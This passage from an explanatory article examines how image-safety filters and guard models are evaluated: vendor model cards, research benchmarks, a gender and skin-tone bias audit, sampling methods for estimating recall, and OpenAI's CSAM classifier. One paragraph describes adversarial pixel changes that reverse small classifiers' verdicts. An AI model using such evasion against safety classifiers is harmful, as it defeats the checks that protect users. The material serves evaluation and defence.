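The division matters to anyone using a filter with a different generator. Suppose a company attached the Images 2.0 filters to a generator that produced forbidden images from 60% of the same prompts. If recall stayed at 96.1%, the safe output rate would drop from 99.1% to 97.6%, and harmful images would be almost three times as common. Recall could change too, because the new generator's forbidden images might be easier or harder to recognise.

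In the 2025 scores, adding chat refusals to the filters raised the safety score by only 1.6 percentage points. That gain doesn't measure how much the chat model blocks in live use, where it acts before the filters. The chat model probably refuses many requests that the filters would also have blocked. If so, the filters would account for a smaller share of blocks in live use than in the test.

### What Google reports

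Google publishes model cards for its image generators, but not comparable safety results. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* (June 2026) gives image quality scores on 13 measures for ten models and settings, each with a margin of error. For safety, it lists the kinds of work Google did: automated and human tests during and after training, red teaming by specialists, checks by evaluators outside the development team, and a review before release. It gives no block rate, recall or over-refusal rate. Google says it keeps refining its automated evaluations to reduce false positives and negatives, so it evidently measures these errors or at least looks for them.

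The card isn't for Google's newest image model, which Alessio and Segaran (2026) introduced on 8 December in *Nano Banana 3 brings precise creative control to your images*. An earlier card from February, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026), has nearly the same safety text. It also gives no figures and refers readers to the underlying language model's card for more detail.

The numbers in that document, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card*, describe the language model's text answers, not the pictures that the image model draws. They are changes from the previous model: −3.1% for the safety of answers to text, −2.3% for answers about images, and −10.4% for "unjustified refusals". The starting rates aren't given, so a reader can't work out how often the language model breaks the rules.

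OpenAI reports a similar test for one kind of harmful image, those that could help someone make dangerous substances. In April it tested its safety monitor on 772 of these images, after an expert had found that a few of the generator's pictures were accurate enough to help a novice. OpenAI says that recall and precision were "comparable" to those of its text filters, but gives neither figure. The September card repeats the comparison and also omits the number of images.

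Google publishes no figures, so outsiders can't check its results. Its filters aren't necessarily worse than OpenAI's, but readers can see the problems with OpenAI's tests, such as the small categories and the two results for Images 2.0, only because OpenAI published its numbers. Google DeepMind's *Imagen 4 Model Card* says that the model performed "similar to or better than" Imagen 3 in tests for violence, hate and sexualised images. That would be true whether both models broke the rules once in a thousand prompts or once in five.

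## Researchers' tests on collections of labelled images

Outside researchers can't see Google's test results, but they can run their own images through any filter they can access. Many use a benchmark, which here means a fixed collection of labelled images and a rule for scoring a classifier's results against the labels.

### How researchers built UnsafeBench

Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *UnsafeBench*, collected about 10,000 images and tested eight classifiers on them. They built the collection as follows:

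1. They took 11 categories of harm from an early content policy for OpenAI's image generator DALL·E.
2. They turned the policy's definitions into search terms and had a language model suggest more, such as "Confederate flag" for hate. This gave them 158 terms.
3. They searched LAION-5B, a collection of 5.85 billion captioned images from web pages, and Lexica, a gallery of pictures that people had made with AI. After removing duplicates they had 12,932 images.
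4. Two of the researchers labelled each image safe, unsafe or not applicable. The third label was mainly for images that nobody could judge, such as blurry ones. Where the two disagreed, a third researcher also labelled the image, and the majority decided.
5. They assigned each unsafe image to the one category that fitted best.

The final set has 6,098 safe and 4,048 unsafe images. The researchers dropped the other 2,786, including 29% of the images from Lexica and 13% of those from LAION-5B, whereas a live filter has to classify blurry images too.

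The safe images in UnsafeBench all came from searches for harmful things, so they probably resemble harmful images more than ordinary photographs do. A search for "swastika" might return a Hindu temple, for example. A filter is therefore likely to have a higher false positive rate on UnsafeBench than on ordinary photographs. Unsafe images also make up 40% of the set, far more than in ordinary traffic.

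Researchers often report how far annotators agree as a kappa score, which corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means that the annotators agreed no more often than chance would predict, and 1 means that they always agreed. The 2024 preprint gives a kappa of 0.47. The conference version, *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2025), gives 0.697 and an agreement rate of 78%, although both versions report the same number of images with each label. If the annotators used the three labels about as often as they appear in the final set, chance agreement would be about 37%. They would then have agreed on about 66% of images if the preprint's kappa is right, and about 81% if the conference version's is.

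Disputed labels limit how well any classifier can score. If 10% of the safe labels and 10% of the unsafe labels were wrong, a flawless classifier would seem to miss 405 unsafe images and raise 610 false alarms, giving it an F1 score of 0.88.

### UnsafeBench's results in 2024

Five of the eight classifiers were small, specialised models. Q16 compares an image's embedding with one embedding for morally positive content and one for morally negative content. MultiHeaded has a separate output for each of five kinds of harm. The other three specialised models, which mainly detect sexual content, were Stable Diffusion's safety checker, a detector from the organisation that created LAION-5B, and NudeNet. The remaining three classifiers were general vision-language models: LLaVA, InstructBLIP and OpenAI's GPT-4V.

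Qu and colleagues scored each classifier only on the categories it was meant to cover. The table shows F1 scores for the five classifiers that cover the most categories, followed by GPT-4V's results for each type of image.

| Category | Q16 | MultiHeaded | LLaVA | InstructBLIP | GPT-4V | GPT-4V, real | GPT-4V, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.25 |
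| Harassment | 0.48 | – | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Violence | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Self-harm | 0.48 | – | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Sexual | – | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Shocking | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Illegal activity | 0.57 | – | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Deception | 0.65 | – | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.42 |
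| Political | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.91 |
| Health | 0.50 | – | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.62 |
| Spam | – | – | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.17 |

GPT-4V had the highest overall F1 score, at 0.71. Qu and colleagues concluded that classifiers were much better at recognising sexual and shocking images than hateful ones.

Part of that difference comes from the test set. F1 depends on the share of images that are harmful, and the published error rates imply that only about 16% of the images in the hate category were hateful. GPT-4V caught 85.6% of the hateful images and wrongly flagged 42.5% of the harmless ones. If 40% of the images had been hateful, matching the share of harmful images in UnsafeBench as a whole, the same error rates would have given an F1 of about 0.69 instead of 0.42. A category can therefore look hard to classify because the search terms returned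 few harmful images.

F1 can also rank classifiers differently from recall. Q16 had a higher F1 for hate than GPT-4V because of its lower false positive rate, 16.6%, but it caught only 69.4% of the hateful images. A platform that has people review every flagged image might still prefer GPT-4V, which caught more of them. Both classifiers missed the same 58 hateful images, including some with tattooed swastikas and the "Happy Merchant", an antisemitic caricature.

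The wording of the prompt made a large difference to GPT-4V. Its F1 score was 0.61 when Qu and colleagues only asked it to classify the image as safe or unsafe. Adding their definitions raised the score to 0.68, and telling the model to forget its own definition raised it to 0.71. The published results use a majority vote over all three prompts and count a refusal to answer as "unsafe".

Researchers who test image generators often grade the pictures with Q16 and NudeNet together, counting a picture as harmful if either model flags it. On the UnsafeBench categories that the pair covers, this method had an F1 of 0.665. Grading errors could therefore make a generator's measured rate of harmful pictures much higher or lower than its true rate.

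### Real photographs and generated pictures

GPT-4V did about equally well on real and generated images, with an overall F1 of 0.712 and 0.707. For the smaller classifiers, the result depended on their training. These are the F1 scores for sexual images:

| Classifier | Trained on | Real | Generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion checker | No extra training | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| LAION detector | Real images | 0.78 | 0.68 |
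| NudeNet | Real images | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| MultiHeaded | Generated images | 0.69 | 0.82 |

When Qu and colleagues examined the mistakes, they noticed that classifiers often failed to flag nudity in a painted style and grids of four or nine smaller pictures. To test whether these features caused the mistakes, they took real images that a classifier had correctly flagged, gave copies an oil-painting style at six strengths, and arranged other copies in grids of three sizes. After removing altered images whose content had changed, they had 17 originals and 153 variations. The classifiers generally got fewer right as the style grew stronger or the grids larger.

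This supports their explanation, but the sample is small. It also contains only images that the classifier had got right, so the classifier's accuracy could not rise. Qu and colleagues also counted harmful images as still harmful after they were turned into paintings, though they call this an open question.

The researchers also tested deliberate tampering. Someone with a copy of a classifier can calculate tiny changes to an image's pixels that reverse its verdict. Under the strongest of these attacks, the five small classifiers got at most 0.3% of images right, though they had classified all of them correctly before the changes. LLaVA still got 71% of the real images right. The researchers couldn't run the attack on GPT-4V because it requires access to the model's internals. Most commercial filters are protected from this particular method for the same reason. An F1 score on unaltered images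 doesn't measure how well a classifier resists such attacks.

### VisionHarm-C

Xu and colleagues built a benchmark called VisionHarm-C to test their own guard model, SafeVision. It has 2,863 images, of which 650 are real and 2,213 generated. They collected prompts from earlier research and from GPT-4o, and generated the images with Janus Pro, Flux.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 2.1. The researchers labelled every image themselves and gave more than 300 several labels.

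SafeVision had an accuracy of 91.3%, compared with 75.8% for GPT-4o, 54.5% for LlavaGuard and 47.5% for Llama Guard 3, an earlier Meta guard model that also accepts images. Each model received a prompt with the benchmark's definitions.

The categories are poorly suited to studying hate, violence and misconduct. Six of the 14 harmful categories concern nudity or sexual content, others cover alcohol and ID cards, and none is named "hate". A model that did well on sexual images could therefore do well overall.

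Xu and colleagues also built a much larger collection, VisionHarm-T, with about 500,000 images from the web. To select the harmful images, the researchers gave four vision-language models a category's definition, asked whether each candidate image belonged to it, and kept the image only if all four answered yes. This method is cheap, but it removes the images on which the models disagree, which are probably the hardest for a filter to classify. SafeVision's 92.0% accuracy on this collection may therefore be a poor guide to how well it classifies borderline images.

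### The SingGuard comparison

*SingGuard* tested its own models and twelve others on six sets of images in June 2026, with no accompanying text. The table shows the F1 scores for eight of the models.

| Model | UnsafeBench | Sexual | Hateful memes | Weapons | Crime scenes | Violence | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SingGuard-4B | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| GuardReasoner-VL | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
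| GPT-5.1 | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| LlavaGuard | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.78 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 0.43 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.0025 | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.47 |

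The average gives each set the same weight, whatever its size or difficulty. Four models had perfect scores on the violence set, so that set no longer distinguishes between them.

GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro scored much lower on UnsafeBench than GPT-4V did two years earlier, when it got 0.717 on the benchmark's test portion. The newer models are probably not worse at recognising harmful images. UnsafeBench counts political, health and spam images as unsafe, and the definitions that Xu and colleagues wrote out for these categories include politicians, ballot boxes and vaccination. Few companies would want a filter to block all of those. A model that applied a more ordinary policy would pass many of them, and each would count as a miss. Qu and colleagues had also tuned their prompts to their own definitions, which raised GPT-4V's F1 by 10 percentage points.

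### Policy or perception

Llama Guard 3 Vision's F1 score on weapons is 0.0025, close to the minimum of zero. If the model raised no false alarms, it flagged about one weapon image in 800. The same calculation for violence gives about one image in ten. The SingGuard team sees such results as a reason to train guard models on a balanced set of images. But a model can fail to flag a picture of a gun either because it doesn't recognise the gun or because its policy doesn't forbid pictures of guns.

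The model's other scores suggest that policy is a large part of the explanation. It scored an F1 of 0.83 for sexual images and 0.72 for crime scenes, so it can clearly process pictures and return a verdict in the right format. The weapons set came from Open Images, a general collection of photographs, so many of its pictures may show a weapon with nobody in danger. AWS's written definition of violence requires an intent to harm, so it wouldn't cover those pictures either.

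Policy may not fully explain why the model misses weapons. Xu and colleagues tested the same model on a different set of weapon images and gave it a policy that listed knives and guns as unsafe. It still caught only 25.8% of the weapon images, compared with 54.3% of violent images and 88.9% of sexual ones. The model may have failed to detect the other weapons, or it may have kept applying the policy it learned in training. Xu and colleagues list it among the models that don't adapt to new policies, which fits the second explanation.

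LlavaGuard's results show that a single very low score may prove little. Its F1 score for weapons was 0.92 in the SingGuard comparison, but its accuracy on weapons was 0% in Xu and colleagues' test. Xu and colleagues describe weapons as an unseen category for LlavaGuard, although their table lists "weapons and substance abuse" among the categories in its training collection. The two teams used different images and prompts, and perhaps different versions of the model. Whatever caused the zero, a model family that scored 0.92 on one set of weapon photographs can probably recognise weapons.

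A harmful image could enter Xu and colleagues' VisionHarm-T collection only if four models, including InternVL2.5, answered yes to a question that named one category. When the researchers later tested InternVL2.5 on the collection, they gave it the whole policy and asked which category applied, and its accuracy was only 53.4%. InternVL2.5 had already recognised the harmful content, so many of its mistakes probably came from choosing between categories or applying the policy.

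A tester could separate the two explanations by asking two questions about each image: "Is there a gun in this picture?" and "Does this picture break the following rule?" If a model answers yes and then no, it detected the gun but didn't apply the rule. None of the published scores for Llama Guard 3 Vision separates the two explanations this way. The difference matters to a customer because a clearer policy might help a model that follows instructions and detects the gun, but it can't help a model that doesn't detect the gun. A score of 0.0025 on weapons wouldn't be a fault for a hunting forum that allows pictures of rifles.

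Another limitation of Xu and colleagues' single-category tests is that a filter that blocked every image would score 100%. The scored images must all have been harmful, because several classifiers got exactly 0% on sets outside their speciality. NudeNet, for instance, got 0% on weapons, but it would have correctly passed at least some harmless images if the set had contained any. "Accuracy" in these tests is therefore recall, the share of harmful images that a classifier catches.

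### Pairs of images that differ in one feature

In most collections, harmful and harmless images differ in many ways, so a classifier could do well by learning, for example, that dark, blurry pictures are more often violent. *SafetyPairs* (Helbling, Palaskar and colleagues, 2025) tries to rule this out with pairs of images that differ only in the feature that breaks the policy. One picture might show a person making a rude gesture, and the other the same person with an open hand.

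They started with unsafe images from the LlavaGuard collection, each of which came with a policy and a written reason why the image broke it. Then they did the following:

1. GPT-4o wrote a short instruction for an edit that would remove the harmful feature and leave the rest alone.
2. Flux Kontext, an image-editing model, made four attempts at the edit.
3. GPT-4o answered about five yes-or-no questions on each result. Some checked that the harmful feature was gone, and others that nothing else had changed.
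4. If no attempt passed, the process started again with a new instruction, up to three times in all.
5. The researchers checked the edits that had passed.

The automatic check rejected 72% of the edits, and the researchers rejected 23% of the rest, so about 22% survived. This produced 1,510 pairs, or 3,020 images.

The researchers then showed eight vision-language models one image at a time, along with the policy, and asked whether the image broke it. For comparison, they ran the same test on a balanced selection from the original LlavaGuard collection.

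| Model | Accuracy, LlavaGuard images | Accuracy, SafetyPairs | Recall, LlavaGuard images | Recall, SafetyPairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 72.9% | 69.9% | 67.4% | 61.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 66.9% | 63.2% | 44.5% | 37.0% |
| InternVL3 8B | 67.9% | 64.3% | 46.8% | 37.1% |
| InternVL3 14B | 62.5% | 57.9% | 31.6% | 20.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 75.3% | 73.0% | 69.9% | 64.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 70.9% | 67.0% | 55.3% | 47.0% |
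| LLaVA 1.5 7B | 67.3% | 67.1% | 51.2% | 43.6% |
| GPT-4o | 68.1% | 63.1% | 46.2% | 39.2% |

Helbling and colleagues describe a consistent drop in accuracy of about five percentage points, but in their table the drop ranges from 0.2 to 5.0 points and averages 3.3. The pairs are only slightly harder to classify than the original collection.

Recall on the unsafe image in each pair fell by 6 to 11 points, most likely because of how the pairs were selected. An unsafe image was included only if a small edit could remove its harmful feature, and such a feature is probably easier to overlook than, say, a room covered in blood. The edits themselves don't seem to be the main reason, because the unsafe images were unedited originals and the models judged each one without seeing its partner. On the edited images, seven of the eight models had a false positive rate about the same as on ordinary safe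 images, or lower. Only GPT-4o's was noticeably higher, at about 13% compared with 10%.

The pairs are more useful for showing what kind of mistake a model makes. By far the most common was calling both images safe, meaning the model missed the harmful feature or didn't treat it as harmful. GPT-4o caught 39% of the unsafe images and passed about 87% of the safe ones, so it got both images right in between about 26% and 39% of pairs. A company could make the same results sound better by reporting them as 63% accuracy.

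Some of LLaVA 1.5's mistakes do seem to come from perception. Helbling and colleagues measured the similarity between the image encoder's embeddings of the two images in each pair, and found that the model made more mistakes on pairs with more similar embeddings. If the encoder produces almost the same numbers for a raised middle finger and an open hand, the language model that receives them has little information to tell the two gestures apart.

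### False alarms on photographs of women

All these benchmarks combine many kinds of people and pictures into one score. Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024), in *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, instead compared how often classifiers flag harmless photographs of different groups of people. They tested three classifiers for sexual content on captioned photographs from two public collections, Google Conceptual Captions and MS-COCO, for which annotators had already recorded the apparent gender and skin tone of the people shown. The researchers treated every photograph as harmless, so they counted any flag as a false positive.

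| Classifier | Conceptual Captions, women | Conceptual Captions, men | MS-COCO, women | MS-COCO, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-CNN, a small image network | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Classifier from LAION | 18.5% | 0.7% | 5.1% | 0.8% |
| Stable Diffusion's safety checker | 5.5% | 4.1% | 1.2% | 1.2% |

On Conceptual Captions, the LAION classifier flagged photographs of women 28 times as often as photographs of men. The overall false positive rate of 7.5% does not show this difference. At the rates found in this test, the overall rate would be about 15% on an app where four in five photographs show women.

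Some of the 18.5% may not be mistakes. Conceptual Captions came from an automatic crawl of the web, and the researchers say that it may contain more pictures that resemble sexual content. The difference is smaller on MS-COCO, but that collection shows everyday scenes, so such content is a less likely explanation. In both collections, most of the flagged women were playing sports, eating or posing for a camera. When the researchers mapped which parts of the images had influenced the LAION classifier most, the maps centred on faces, especially women's. One map highlighted a woman's face although a man beside her wore far fewer clothes.

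The safety checker wrongly flagged pictures of sausages, bananas and doughnuts, apparently because their shapes resembled its forbidden concepts. It also wrongly flagged 131 of 11,685 photographs without any people, while the LAION classifier wrongly flagged one.

The rates also varied with age. The LAION classifier flagged 12.3% of photographs of people aged 15 to 29, compared with 3.5% for ages 30 to 64 and none for older people. The safety checker flagged photographs of children under 15 most often, at 9.1%. Many of the pictures of children that the classifiers flagged showed babies in nappies or without clothes. A company might have good reason to block such a picture even if a parent would regard it as innocent.

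All three classifiers flagged people with lighter skin more often than people with darker skin. The researchers urge caution because the collections have about eight times as many photographs of people with lighter skin. The smaller group in Conceptual Captions still has 1,048 photographs, so chance alone probably doesn't explain a gap as large as the LAION classifier's (8.4% against 1.9%). But the two groups may contain different kinds of photographs or different shares of women, and the researchers didn't separate these effects.

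The audit also didn't measure recall, so it can't show which classifier is best overall. UnsafeBench tested the same safety checker and what appears to be the same LAION classifier, and their F1 scores for sexual images were fairly similar, at 0.79 and 0.74. A customer couldn't tell from those scores alone that one of them treated women and men so differently. The audit needs only harmless photographs, so a company could easily repeat it on a newer guard model before buying.

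### Training on the same source as the test

A classifier can do well on a benchmark because it was trained on similar images labelled by the same people. Qu and colleagues showed this by training their own classifiers on 80% of UnsafeBench and testing them on the other 20% and on five other collections.

| Classifier | F1 on UnsafeBench test images | Average F1 on five other collections |
|---|---|---|
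| Simple classifier on CLIP embeddings | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Retrained LLaVA | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4V, no extra training | 0.72 | 0.83 |

None of the test images were in the training set, yet the simple classifier beat GPT-4V by 14 points on UnsafeBench and lost to it by 8 points elsewhere. The classifier had probably learned what the three annotators tended to call unsafe and which kinds of pictures their searches returned.

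The same effect may have helped SingGuard. Its developers trained it on part of UnsafeBench and on other images of weapons, crime scenes and violence. They kept the official test images out of the training data, but Qu and colleagues did the same. SafeVision's results also suggest an advantage on its developers' own dataset. It beat GPT-4o by 15.5 points on that dataset, VisionHarm-C, but by only 1.1 points on UnsafeBench.

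The generated images in these collections are also ageing. Most of those in UnsafeBench come from early versions of Stable Diffusion, and all three of VisionHarm-C's generators are older than those used in OpenAI's 2026 tests. It isn't clear which way this biases the results. Newer generators make more realistic pictures, which may be easier for a classifier trained on photographs to label correctly. But they can also draw legible text and accurate diagrams, so they can produce kinds of harmful image that the older ones couldn't.

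Keyword searches of the public web are also unlikely to find many private photographs, screenshots of threats or forged payslips, because people rarely post these with descriptive captions. A filter for a messaging app or a bank would have to handle all three kinds of image.

Shared collections have these faults, but other people can check and reuse them, which nobody outside AWS can do with the test behind its 88% figure. Google's team could relabel part of UnsafeBench only because it had the images. A customer could also relabel them to fit its own policy, although Qu and colleagues release the images only on request and for research. At ten seconds per image, one person could relabel the roughly 2,000 test images in less than six hours.

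## Measurements on real user traffic

Relabeling UnsafeBench only shows a customer how a filter performs on that benchmark. To find out how it performs on users' own images, the company running the filter has to check a sample of its traffic. Precision is fairly easy to measure, because reviewers can look at the flagged images and count how many are harmful. Recall is much harder, because the harmful images the filter missed are among all the images nobody reviewed.

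### Estimating how many images the filter missed

Suppose users upload a million images. The filter flags 2,000, and reviewers confirm that 500 of these are harmful, so precision is 25%. The reviewers then check a random 10,000 of the 998,000 unflagged images and find one harmful image. Each image in the sample stands for 99.8 unflagged images, so the filter probably missed about 100 harmful ones. Estimated recall is 500 ÷ (500 + 99.8), or 83%.

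This estimate rests on a single harmful image, and another sample of the same size could easily have contained none or more than one. The 95% range for the average number of harmful images in samples of this size is 0.025 to 5.57. At the low end, reviewers would have a 2.5% chance of finding at least one, and at the high end, a 2.5% chance of finding one or none. Multiplying the two ends of the range by 99.8 gives 3 to 556 missed images, so recall could be anywhere from 47% to over 99%.

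| Harmful images found in the sample of 10,000 | Estimated recall | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 58% to 100% |
| 1 | 83% | 47% to over 99% |
| 2 | 71% | 41% to 95% |
| 3 | 63% | 36% to 89% |

A company could truthfully announce that its reviewers had checked 10,000 images and found no misses, even if its filter was missing two in five harmful images.

Reviewers' mistakes matter more in a sample of real traffic than in a balanced test collection. If a reviewer wrongly labels one harmless image in 10,000 as harmful, the company's estimate will include about 100 false misses per million images. Having a second reviewer check every image labeled harmful takes very little work and removes most of this error.

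Larger samples narrow the range around the estimate, but slowly. If reviewers looked at 100,000 unflagged images and found ten harmful ones, the estimate would still be 83%, with a range of 73% to 91%. Reviewing them at ten seconds per image would take about 280 hours, compared with 28 hours for the smaller sample.

### Sampling more heavily at high scores

Most of a random sample consists of pictures that no classifier would find suspicious, such as pets and receipts. A company that keeps the classifier's scores can instead direct reviewers to the images that almost reached the threshold. It divides the unflagged images into bands by score, reviews a larger share of the high-scoring bands, and corrects for this afterwards:

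estimated misses = sum over all bands of (images in the band × harmful images found ÷ images reviewed)

Suppose 18,000 of the unflagged images score just below the threshold and include 90 of the 100 missed images. The other 980,000 include the remaining ten. If reviewers look at 2,000 images from the first group and 8,000 from the second, they will find about ten harmful images in the first, each representing nine in that group, and usually none in the second.

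Weighting the sample by score makes the recall estimate much steadier. With a random sample of 10,000, the company would have a 37% chance of finding no harmful images and estimating recall at 100%, and a 26% chance of finding two or more and estimating it at 71% or less. With the weighted sample, the estimate would fall between 78% and 92% almost nine times in ten.

Finding no harmful images among 8,000 from the low-scoring band is still consistent with up to about 370 misses in that band, at 95% confidence, which would put recall at only about 52%. The company can therefore report a narrow range for recall only if it has some reason to think that low-scoring images are rarely harmful. A new extremist emblem could make that assumption wrong, because a classifier that has never seen the emblem may give it a score near zero.

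Repeating the sampling every month makes the estimate of recall much more precise. After a year, reviewers would have seen 24,000 images from the high band and 96,000 from the low band. If they found 120 harmful images in the high band and none in the low band, recall would be between about 78% and 87%, provided that the filter and the traffic stayed much the same.

Another way to estimate recall is to compare two filters. If their mistakes are unrelated, the share of harmful images caught by the first filter that the second also catches is an estimate of the second's recall. The mistakes are usually related, as they were for the two layers in OpenAI's April test, so this method tends to overestimate recall.

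Outsiders can sometimes sample unflagged content if it is public, as the Bluesky study did, but they can't do this for images that people send to a company's chatbot.

### Why sampling is hardest for child abuse images

Companies have particularly strong reasons to measure recall for child sexual abuse material (CSAM), but doing so is unusually hard. Possessing it is a crime in most countries, so testers can't collect their own examples. In the United States, even testing an AI model's defences with simulated material is illegal, according to OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025). Companies therefore can't test for CSAM the way OpenAI tests for violence, by writing adversarial prompts and counting the forbidden pictures that result.

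Sampling unflagged uploads would require staff to look through the private pictures of people nobody suspects of wrongdoing. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that its experts review content only when a classifier flags possible abuse. Under that rule, reviewers can measure the classifier's precision but never see the abusive content it misses.

Services find known images by hash matching, which compares an upload's digital fingerprint with those of images that experts have already verified. They can use these matches to measure a classifier's recall on known images without anyone opening unflagged pictures. If hash matching identifies 200 uploads and the classifier would have flagged 170 of them, the classifier's recall on known images is 85%. But its developers may have trained it on some of those same images. The classifier is also mainly used to find images that are not yet on any list, and its recall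 on these could be quite different.

### OpenAI's classifier and its two kinds of test

OpenAI released a new classifier for such images on 16 November 2026 and announced it in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. It is free for organisations that OpenAI approves. On the same day, OpenAI (2026) published a model card with an offline evaluation on a fixed set of labelled images and an online evaluation on live traffic. Few published documents present both together.

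The offline data came through the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US nonprofit that receives reports of such material. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) write in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that the partnership let OpenAI train and test the classifier on access-controlled data from past cases. That gave OpenAI verified labels, which a company can't easily produce by itself.

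ROOST, a nonprofit that makes free safety tools, built the classifier into its review software, Coop, for the launch. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) calls the model card the first ever published for a classifier of this kind. According to ROOST, the card also explains why precision on held-out images (those not used in training) can be very different from precision on real traffic.

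Much of that difference arises because harmful images are rare in real traffic. For example, if 250 uploads in a million are harmful, a classifier that catches 200 of them and wrongly flags 320 harmless images has a precision of 38%. With the same error rates, its precision would be 99.96% on a test set where half the images are harmful.

Precision on live traffic also depends on the other detection tools the service runs. If hash matching removes known images first, the classifier receives fewer harmful images but nearly the same number of harmless ones as before, so its precision falls. If hash matching removes half of the 250 harmful images in the example, the classifier makes 100 correct flags and 320 wrong ones, a precision of 24%. The service as a whole may still catch more harmful images than before.

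### How 48% fewer flags nearly doubles precision

Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that, in the online comparison, OpenAI estimated the new classifier would flag 48% fewer user uploads than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive images. It also reports that images flagged by the new classifier were about twice as likely to contain abuse.

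The second result follows from the first. Precision is the share of flags that are correct. If the number of correct flags stays the same and total flags fall to 52% of their former number, precision rises by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.52, or 1.92. For example, if the old tool made 1,000 flags and 200 were correct, its precision was 20%. The new tool makes 520 flags, of which the same 200 are correct, so its precision is 38%.

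The ratio gives little information about how precise either tool was. Precision could have risen from 1% to 1.9%, or from 40% to 77%. But because the new classifier's precision can't exceed 100%, the old tool's can't have been higher than about 52%, so roughly half or more of its flags must have been wrong. The number of false alarms fell by at least 48%, and by more if the old tool was fairly precise. In the example, they fell from 800 to 320, or by 60%.

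The main difficulty in measuring recall on live traffic is that the number of harmful images is unknown. Comparing two classifiers on the same uploads also avoids this problem, because the number is the same for both, so equal finds mean equal recall. If each classifier found 200 harmful images, both had a recall of 80% if there were 250 in total, or 20% if there were 1,000. OpenAI's comparison is therefore good evidence that the new classifier finds as many harmful images with much less work for reviewers, but it can't show how many both tools miss. The two may also find different images, in which case running both would catch more than either alone.

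Another company shouldn't expect the same 48%. The next table uses the two classifiers from the example, with the same error rates, and varies how many harmful images users upload.

| Harmful images per million uploads | Flags, old tool | Flags, new classifier | Reduction in flags | Precision, old tool | Precision, new classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 820 | 340 | 59% | 2.4% | 5.9% |
| 250 | 1,000 | 520 | 48% | 20% | 38% |
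| 2,500 | 2,800 | 2,320 | 17% | 71% | 86% |

On a service with a lot of abuse, most flags are correct under either tool, so switching to the more precise one removes only a small share of them. On a service with very little abuse, the switch would cut reviewers' work by more than half, but almost every remaining flag would still be wrong.

In 2025, OpenAI said it used a classifier from the child-safety organisation Thorn on uploads. OpenAI's existing tool may or may not be that classifier, so the 48% isn't necessarily a result for Thorn's product.

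Counting flags before and after the launch would have been a poor substitute for this comparison, because OpenAI introduced warnings in ChatGPT at the same time. The warnings interrupt people who look for abusive material, so if they work, flags will fall even if the classifier stays the same. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI also removes the flagged conversation and pauses the user's access for 24 hours.

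### The partners' figures

Three companies that tried the classifier early reported their own results. At fal, which hosts image and video generators for developers, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new abuse material. At invideo AI, which makes video software, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. SafetyKit, which sells moderation tools, found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations.

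The figures for fal and invideo AI measure different things, so they don't show that the classifier is nearly three times as precise at fal. The fal figure leaves out flags with lower confidence, which are more often wrong. The invideo AI figure counts cases rather than images, and a ban is a decision about an account. A company may ban someone because of other evidence, or hold back when the evidence is doubtful.

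A single set of flags could produce both numbers. Suppose a classifier flags 100 images, 60 of them with high confidence. Reviewers confirm 43 of those 60 and 7 of the other 40. The 50 confirmed images come from ten accounts, because people who upload one such image often upload several, and the 50 false alarms come from 30 other accounts. The company opens one case per account and bans the ten accounts with confirmed images. It could then report that reviewers confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags, that reviewers confirmed 50% of all flags, or that 25% of cases led to a ban.

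The two services probably also receive different amounts of abuse, which would change precision even if they counted in the same way.

SafetyKit's 90% is a kind of recall. Calculating it requires knowing which cases were harmful, so the figure can't include harmful cases that nobody had found. The result is also for drawings and animations, which are only part of what the classifier has to detect, and it doesn't carry over to photographs.

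More partners will soon be able to measure their own precision, because ROOST says that OpenAI approves only organisations that can review flagged content and report it to NCMEC. Their results would be comparable only if they agreed on a unit, a confidence level and a definition of "confirmed".

### Lower recall for images tagged Black

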